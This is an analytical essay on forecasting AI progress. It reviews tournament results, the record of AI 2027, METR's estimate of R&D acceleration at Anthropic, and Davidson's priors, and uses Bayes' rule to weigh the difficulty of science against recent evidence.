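On average, superforecasters gave these four outcomes a probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who knew less about AI, were further off. The four results aren't independent surprises, though, because a single advance in language models could improve all of them.

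Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, summarized participants' arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. These arguments concern AI in general, so they may not explain the mathematics forecasts. Participants who expected a long wait argued that scaling laws might fail, that AI might need new breakthroughs, and that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Those who expected a shorter wait pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

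The same forecasters were much too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The participants underestimated test scores but overestimated progress in technologies that need large plants and cheap energy, so they weren't simply cautious about every new technology.

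Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute warns that both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, both rules rely on the past behaviour of the quantity being forecast rather than on any general view about how hard science is.

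### A debate from December 2023

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute over language models as a debate between two invented characters, a Skeptic and a Believer. The essay appeared nine months before the first reasoning model, and both characters make claims that we can now check.

The Skeptic first predicts that good text will run out in 2024 and that an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper will need 10^35 operations of training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of that size would take about 600 quadrillion tokens. The Skeptic estimates that this is 100,000 times as much text as developers had, a gap that a few twofold improvements in efficiency could never close.

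Text did become scarce enough to change what companies do, but the shortage didn't stop them. The Skeptic saw only two possible ways around the shortage, generated data and self-play, in which models learn from their own attempts, and doubted that either would work. Companies now rely on both.

The figure of 10^35 was much further off. It was an estimate of how many operations it would take to train a model to write paper-length text that readers couldn't tell from a human's. Training Grok 4 took 200 million times fewer operations. Even if the largest training runs of 2026 used a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, they would fall short by a factor of two million. Yet models of this generation have settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Research requires getting the argument right, which evidently takes far less compute than imitating a human author perfectly.

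The Believer explains how reinforcement learning could get around the shortage. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that success until the model solves it ten times in a hundred, then ninety, and developers can move on to harder problems. The Skeptic replies that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add new abilities rather than bring out existing ones. The Skeptic also points to the software test SWE-bench, where GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. The Believer was clearly right here, since by November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81% of a somewhat easier version that people had checked for unfair questions.

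But the Believer also claims that a trend which has lasted through a 100-million-fold increase in compute should last through another increase of that size. This is mostly untested, because Grok 4 took only about 25 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Much of the improvement since 2023 came from reinforcement learning and better data, so we can't tell how much improvement larger training runs alone would have produced.

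Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040. The other 30% was for the Skeptic being right about language models and anything like them, partly because other technologies, such as fusion power and flying cars, are possible in theory but have proved extremely hard in practice. Patel also observed that sceptics who explained away GPT-4's abilities had not predicted them.

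### The record of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizons and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which in their scenario led to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They included many numbers, partly so that people could check the scenario.

Two of its early milestones were not met on time. It predicted that by mid-2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the software test, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. In November the best models scored about 81% and 66%. Other predictions for 2025 came true. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, but these were too unreliable to become popular. Coding agents began to change how programmers worked, and the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month.

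In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, also raised the February average from about 65% to 75%. At about 65% of the scenario's pace, its rapid move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

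The forecasters' own dates have changed a lot. In April 2026, after agents had improved at coding faster than expected, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters define this as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Three months later, the forecasters made a much larger revision.

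METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Because of METR's estimate, they now all expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration METR found, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

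Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's publicly released models gave them little reason to expect more, because the acceleration was clear only after METR included unreleased ones. A forecast based on a recent trend can therefore underestimate progress when outsiders see the trend late.

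This result is less certain than an Olympiad medal. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was 1.3-fold or threefold, and the lower figure is at the top of Greenblatt's range. Outsiders also can't check the evidence Anthropic redacted. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is much less favourable to *AI 2027*, because agents inside OpenAI and Google handle far shorter tasks than the scenario predicted.

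### Two forecasts from November 2026

Patel revised his forecast soon after METR's assessment. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

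The main reason was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. Patel agrees with Toby Ord that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, but thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. The researcher Sholto Douglas has told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, which suggests patient searching can find important improvements.

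This is a good argument for faster AI research, but the claim about every field also depends on Patel's expectation that automated AI research will fit so many years of progress into one that the remaining weaknesses disappear. Simon and Hinton also inferred success at whole jobs from success at some tasks, and Patel made a similar inference in 2023 when he asked Grant Sanderson about Olympiad gold. AI won the medal sooner than most forecasters expected, but the win meant less than Patel had thought.

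In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues, as he has for a year and a half, that models are less productive because they can't learn as people do. The forecast depends on AI researchers solving that problem. Patel doesn't say that today's models can already do most jobs.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 27, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

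Erdil also expects rapid progress. He forecasts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doubts there would be an explosion with a fixed supply of compute and real-world data. That would require better AI to keep finding more efficient ways to use both, through many tenfold improvements, and he thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely. His doubt is about this one mechanism and doesn't rely on the slow history of science in general.

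METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a 2025 survey in which eight experts gave a median probability of 20% to a threefold speed-up in AI progress before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. The survey defined this as making as much progress in two years as AI made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because it was a roughly twofold speed-up at one company, measured by test scores and not effective compute.

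### Scores and effects in the world

For quantities that people already measure, recent trends have been a better guide than general caution. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on test scores, and *AI 2027* overestimated it. But a trend that runs at 65% or 75% of its forecast pace is still fast, and the two late milestones from 2025 were close misses.

Forecasts about jobs and finished products have been wrong by much more. Hinton was roughly right about AI reading scans but wrong about what would happen to radiologists' jobs, and engineers had cars that could drive themselves long before they had driverless taxis. Amodei made a smaller error of this kind in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports Amodei's defence that the prediction came true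 at Anthropic, though not everywhere, and calls it clearly wrong. Even at Anthropic the timing is doubtful, because Chan and colleagues put AI's share of approved code at only a little over 80% in May 2026. Amodei also told Patel that AI's abilities had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but he was judging his own forecasts from memory.

Coding agents, however, became popular so quickly that they surprised Kokotajlo and colleagues in early 2026. Software needs no factories or road tests, and a company can start using a model the day it finishes training it. The gap between test scores and practical effects is therefore likely to be smaller in AI research than in hospitals, although agents' low reliability at OpenAI shows that it hasn't disappeared.

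We can't use these cases to estimate how often each kind of forecast fails, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Simon is quoted far more often than the researchers of 1965 who expected a long wait. Sceptics who were wrong are remembered too. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's aircraft first fell into the Potomac, The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later.

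The tournament is better evidence because it recorded everyone's forecasts in advance, but it also has a selection problem. Only 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute scored them. A question about when AI will win Olympiad gold gets an early answer only if AI wins early. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open, and nobody would have counted the low probabilities as a success. Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this bias. More answers are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

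## How much should the difficulty of science count against recent evidence?

Even where recent trends have given the better forecasts, the slow history of science is still evidence. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine a general expectation with specific observations. The arithmetic is easiest with odds:

odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

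A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. If we would see something half the time when the claim is true and a tenth of the time when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 5.

Suppose a sceptic gives rapid gains a prior of 5% and then makes three observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply to 125, and the odds become 125 to 19, a probability of 87%. If all three observations repeat one fact, like three newspaper stories about the same event, only one ratio counts, and the odds become 5 to 19, a probability of 21%.

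| Prior | Three independent observations | One fact, observed three times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 2.5% |

Two people could agree about every observation and about how surprising each one is on its own, yet end up at 87% and 2.5%. In this example, the overlap between observations matters more than the prior, because treating one fact as three multiplies the odds by an extra factor of 25, while the two priors differ by a factor of about ten.

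Much of the evidence on AI overlaps. The ECI and METR's time horizons both rely heavily on programming tasks. General language models found all three of the autumn proofs, and a computer could check every one. A model that can settle the Navier–Stokes problem is more likely to help with the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not it will ever be good at biology. The second proof therefore adds much less than the first to the support for a claim about research in general. The success rates inside OpenAI are a different kind of evidence, because they come from requests that researchers made in the course of their own work.

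### What 70 years without success implies

Applying Bayes' rule requires a prior. One simple way to choose a prior comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2).

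AI research is usually dated to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI in the next year, and a chance of 1 − 71/81, or about 12%, within the next ten years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains two problems with this calculation. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The result also depends on the unit of time, since counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. The choice of unit matters little now, because both counts give about 12% for the ten years from 2026. But that estimate is still too high because the rule started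 with too high a chance of success.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a chance of 1 in N for the first year. In the simplest version, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's answer. Davidson prefers an N of about 300, within a range from 100 to 1,000, after considering four reference classes:

- Scientific fields have often built the ambitious technologies they set out to build. Davidson lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. This suggests an N of about 300, after allowing for the fact that the list contains only successes.
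- Researchers in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies. If N were much below 100 for each, we should expect several of them to arrive in the same decade, which seems unrealistic.
- History contains perhaps two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might. This suggests an N above 130.
- Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of the notable open conjectures each year, or did when Davidson wrote. Davidson considers this class the least informative.

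Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. The chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 2.6% with an N of 300, and between 0.9% and 5.6% across the rest of the preferred range.

Under the formula, decades of failure also barely change the estimate of a forecaster who already expected a long wait. If N is 300, then 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. So a sceptic who wants a prior far below 5% has to start from the belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures since 1956 aren't enough to justify so low a prior.

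### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of an attempt: a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a system. Both quantities have been growing quickly, so each year contains more attempts. Davidson's central estimates in 2021 for the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting compute. Averaging over several versions gave about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

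Compute has since grown much faster than in Davidson's cautious scenario, in which the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million. With the fall in prices he assumed, that would buy about 6.5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 used nearly as many, about 5 × 10^26, in 2025, eleven years earlier.

AI research has already used up many attempts without reaching AGI, which lowers the estimate, but the coming years will contain more attempts than expected, which raises it. Restarting Davidson's count from Grok 4, with the same initial scepticism, gives roughly a 13% chance of AGI in the next ten years if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and about 8% if it grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip supply has.

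A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work, calls the whole method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning in a research programme. Davidson accepts that real progress isn't a series of identical attempts. But after about 50 years, a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of the simple model's. The more important limitation is that Davidson deliberately ignores how good AI has become, so the result is only a prior, and quoting it as a forecast leaves out that evidence.

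### Which past cases count?

A prior also depends on the reference class, and AI fits at least three. As a science, it belongs with fields that took most of a century to reach their main goals. As a technology with measured performance, it belongs with chips and crop yields, whose record supports a prior of between one in fifty and one in ten for sustained fast improvement. As an industrial build-out, it belongs with projects whose speed depends mostly on how quickly companies can raise money and build factories and power stations, and nobody has counted how often such projects keep their pace.

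Philosophers call the choice between such classes the reference class problem. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Meta question here* illustrates it with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Cryonics looks hopeless when grouped with religious promises of eternal life, but much better when grouped with medical treatments based on an accepted scientific theory.

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can average the priors those classes give. If 10% and 0.5% seem equally likely to be the right prior, the average is a little over 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the higher number, so a very low prior requires confidence that the classes with higher priors are wrong.

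Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this for years. They call a forecast based on similar past cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the case at hand an inside view. In the 2005 exchange reproduced in Hanson's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky said that if it isn't obvious which past cases to use, people can't make up their own set and call the result an outside view, because their choice will reflect the answer they want. Hanson replied that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

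Some psychological experiments that Yudkowsky describes in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* support Hanson up to a point. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was normal for them. In another study, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail had made people more confident without making them faster.

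But the students were predicting something they had done many times. Yudkowsky's test is whether the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Forecasts about advanced AI fail this test badly, so people disagree about which past events to compare it with, a dispute Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One critic grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky, if he had to choose, would group it with the origin of life.

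An outside view can also favour rapid change. Hanson's historical series implies that after the next great transition the world economy would double every week to every month, compared with about every 15 years now. That is far more extreme than most AI companies' forecasts.

### When the causes change

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2008, in a series of posts that includes Hanson's *Friendliness Factors*. Yudkowsky accepted Moore's law as a guide to the next few years, but he objected to extending it past the point where machines replace the human engineers, because the trend depends on how fast those engineers think. Hanson answered that whether two things are similar depends on the purpose. A hammer is similar to a mask if you want something to hang on a wall, but not if you want to know how much effort it takes to carry.

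The history of science is a reasonable starting point for the claim about continued gains, which concerns how long a measured technology can keep improving. People still pay for AI research and direct it, and AI passes Yudkowsky's test because it differs from chips no more than corn differs from heart medicine. The history is a poor starting point for the claim about self-sustaining acceleration, because none of the earlier cases is similar in the relevant way to AI doing its own research.

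The debate also gives a reason not to rely too much on the outside view. Hanson accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that directly programmed AI was many decades away, and guessed that detailed copies of human brains would arrive first. Trained neural networks are now far ahead of brain copies. But the main disagreement, over whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, is still open, and no AI has done this yet. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%.

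Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the term "outside view" causes trouble. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he lists the things people use it for, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts and rejecting an idea because it sounds strange. Only about a fifth of the uses he hears involve a reference class. The experiments that gave the outside view its credibility didn't test the other methods. He recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

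A later reviewer of the post disagreed, writing that remembering to take an outside view had often improved their judgments, and that misuse of a word is no reason to ban it. The reviewer's milder advice was to ask people what they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his own advice. Another commenter kept the two terms as labels for reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either is better.

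His advice is useful here because "science is hard" combines several of these methods. Falling research productivity in chips is a measurement, while the claim that AI resembles chips or medicine is an analogy. The feeling that a machine better than any scientist is too strange to arrive by 2030 is neither, so it shouldn't lower the prior as if it were a measurement.

### Does a trend need an explanation?

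The Oxford physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that we learn about the world by raising and lowering the probabilities of theories. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he accepts Bayes' rule as mathematics but denies that scientific theories have probabilities at all. He argues that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them, and that no number of past sunrises justifies the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity* quotes his claim that there is no such thing as a "purely predictive, explanationless theory". Applied to AI, his view implies that a rising line on a graph gives us no reason to expect the line to continue.

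Deutsch also argues that we can't predict a future that depends on discoveries, because predicting a discovery would mean having already made it. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 could not have included nuclear power. Even if they had known about it, they might have forecast that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they could not have foreseen the environmental movement that opposed it.

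It is fair to ask for an explanation of the scaling trend, but sceptics also need to explain the trend they rely on, the fall in research productivity. Economists disagree about the causes of that fall, and only some of the proposed causes would apply to AI systems. Scaling has continued at least partly because larger models learn rarer patterns in text and companies keep paying for larger models. From this explanation we can also identify what would end the trend, such as a lack of money, chips or good data.

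Deutsch's point about discoveries proves less than it seems to, because people can sometimes predict progress without predicting the discoveries behind it. Nobody in 1975 could have described a transistor of 2010, but people who extended Moore's law predicted the density of chips quite well. They didn't need to know how engineers would solve each problem, only that there were many possible solutions and a strong reason to look for them. Deutsch's argument is stronger when a forecast depends on one particular missing idea. If AI can't match human experts until somebody finds a way for models to keep learning on the job, we can't tell from past scores when that will happen.

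Walker adds an objection to the arithmetic from the economist Ken Binmore. Bayesian decision theory makes sense in a "small world", such as a card game, where we can list every possibility in advance, but the future of AI is a large world. A likelihood ratio depends on how probable an observation would be if the claim were false, and the claim could be false in many ways that nobody has thought of. This is a good reason not to take the second digit of any estimate seriously. The calculation can still show when somebody's prior, evidence and conclusion are inconsistent.

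### Have companies trained for the tests?

Companies choose which benchmark results to publish, and they train models on tasks like the ones in the tests. Scores would then go up even if models weren't getting much better at anything else.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing a high test score if rapid gains are coming, and a 60% chance if they aren't, because companies train for the test. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. By Bayes' rule, three independent scores of that kind would raise a 5% prior probability of rapid gains to 15%.

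The objection doesn't account for the best evidence, though. The problems solved in the autumn proofs had no known answers for models to train on, and agents at OpenAI also got better at requests that didn't come from benchmark designers.

The difficulty of science counts more against claims about open-ended work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents write AI research papers and asked experts to judge them instead of submitting them for blind peer review. The experts clearly rejected the papers. Since no computer can mark such work, the failure suggests that training on checkable tasks has so far carried over only partly to the rest of research.

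### When we can see the mechanism

Optimists sometimes argue that the history of other sciences no longer matters because we can now watch AI improve. Similarly, if a kitchen needs only a coat of paint, knowing how long the average renovation takes does little to help the owner predict when it will be finished.

This can be right without violating Bayes' rule, because strong evidence outweighs the prior. Engineers could plot the path of the first Moon rocket with no record of earlier Moon flights because they understood each part of the problem precisely. With AI, we are closer to that kind of understanding for some parts of the mechanism than for others.

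Scaling laws predict a model's loss well enough that the history of other technologies, such as corn yields, adds nothing, but they don't predict its abilities, so that history is still of some use there. The mechanism behind self-sustaining acceleration is the least understood. Estimates of β for AI software are consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown, so its values in other fields still matter. As with the Christmas shoppers, people who can describe a mechanism in detail tend to trust it too much.

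### The three claims, one at a time

The table applies the method to each claim. The likelihood ratios are judgments, so the results are only as reliable as the reasons for those ratios.

| Claim | Prior | Combined likelihood ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one of the few technologies that improve quickly for decades | 10% | 20 | 69% |
| AI matches experts at research in general by 2036 | 3–13% | 7 | 18–51% |
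| AI progress speeds up threefold before 2029 | 8–20% | 2 | 15–33% |

The prior for continued fast gains is the earlier figure of one in ten. That figure already partly accounts for how scaling works, so scaling laws can't be counted again as evidence. But AI has improved quickly for about ten years, and of the seven slower areas that Bloom and colleagues studied, only cancer research had anything like a good decade. This suggests a likelihood ratio of about 5. The proofs and other results on unsolved problems might add a factor of 2 after allowing for overlap. Another factor of 2 is reasonable for the lack of any slowdown in the November measurements and the improvement inside OpenAI. The combined likelihood ratio is about 20.

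The resulting 69% is the chance that improvement continues for decades. The chance that it continues for the next three years is higher, because a shorter run could also last that long. If there is an even chance that a shorter run lasts another three years, the total is about 85%. Even a prior of one in fifty would give about 64%. Both figures assume compute keeps growing.

The difficulty of science counts for more against the claim about research in general. Davidson's method gives a prior of roughly 3% to 13% for the next ten years, depending on whether we count attempts in years or in increases in compute. We would expect proofs this impressive even if AI mastered checkable tasks and remained mediocre at everything else, so a factor of 5 is generous enough for all the results on checkable tasks together. The improvement in real work at OpenAI might contribute another factor of 2. The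 rejected papers and useless test designs count only slightly against the claim, perhaps by a factor of 0.7, because agents could easily fail at this work in 2026 and still match experts in 2036.

The rule also shows how strong a confident forecaster must think the evidence is. To move from a prior of 13% to Amodei's 90% for a "country of geniuses" within ten years, the evidence must have a combined likelihood ratio of 60. From a prior of 3%, the ratio must be about 290. Amodei may think that skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work more reliably than outsiders can see, or he may reject Davidson's reference classes. Either view would give him a reason for 90%, but the proofs alone do not.

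We can't get a prior by counting past cases of self-sustaining acceleration in AI, so it has to come from people's judgment. The table uses two priors from the survey that METR reported, 8% from superforecasters and 20% from experts. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled deserves a likelihood ratio of only about 2, because the estimate is uncertain and even some people who doubt an explosion expected AI to speed up research a little.

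A threefold speed-up could also come from extra chips and staff, so self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than the table suggests, at least by 2029. To justify Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50% for an explosion before 2029, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of at least 4 starting from the experts' prior, or about 12 starting from the superforecasters'. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a reason for caution, reporting that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

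### Fast gains without a rapid transformation

Some researchers accept the first claim but doubt that the others follow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative. They argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presented an earlier version of this view and compared AI to electricity and the internet.

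Kapoor and colleagues take a position between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want to fit AI into them. In medicine, the first group predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but want to know whether people can make drug testing faster.

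They disagree with the AI companies more about how to interpret the recent evidence than about the prior. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They treat most of the spectacular results as a single piece of evidence that AI is very good at work a computer can check, while the companies treat them as many separate signs of general ability. The evidence so far fits their view of research better than the companies'. It's less clear that the gap is growing, because researchers have only just begun to measure open-ended work well.

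Kapoor and colleagues don't rule out AI that automates AI research, and they plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. They would have a strong reason to change their minds if expert reviewers began to accept the agents' papers on questions the agents had chosen themselves. Success in a field with slow feedback would be even stronger evidence. For example, drugs chosen by AI might have an unusually high success rate in clinical trials, though this would take years to measure.

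Optimists should lower their estimates if scores on checkable tasks keep rising for another two years while experts keep rejecting the agents' open-ended work. That would be hard to explain if skill carried over from one kind of task to the other, as Amodei expects. A clear slowdown in the ECI would count against continued fast gains if training compute were still growing, but not if companies had stopped buying chips, since both sides expect a slowdown in that case.

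The most useful evidence about self-sustaining acceleration would come from an AI company that held its research compute and staff constant for several months and published how quickly its software improved. If each doubling of efficiency took less time than the one before, Erdil and other doubters would have to raise their estimates a lot. If each took longer, even though agents were doing most of the research, Kokotajlo would have to lower his.
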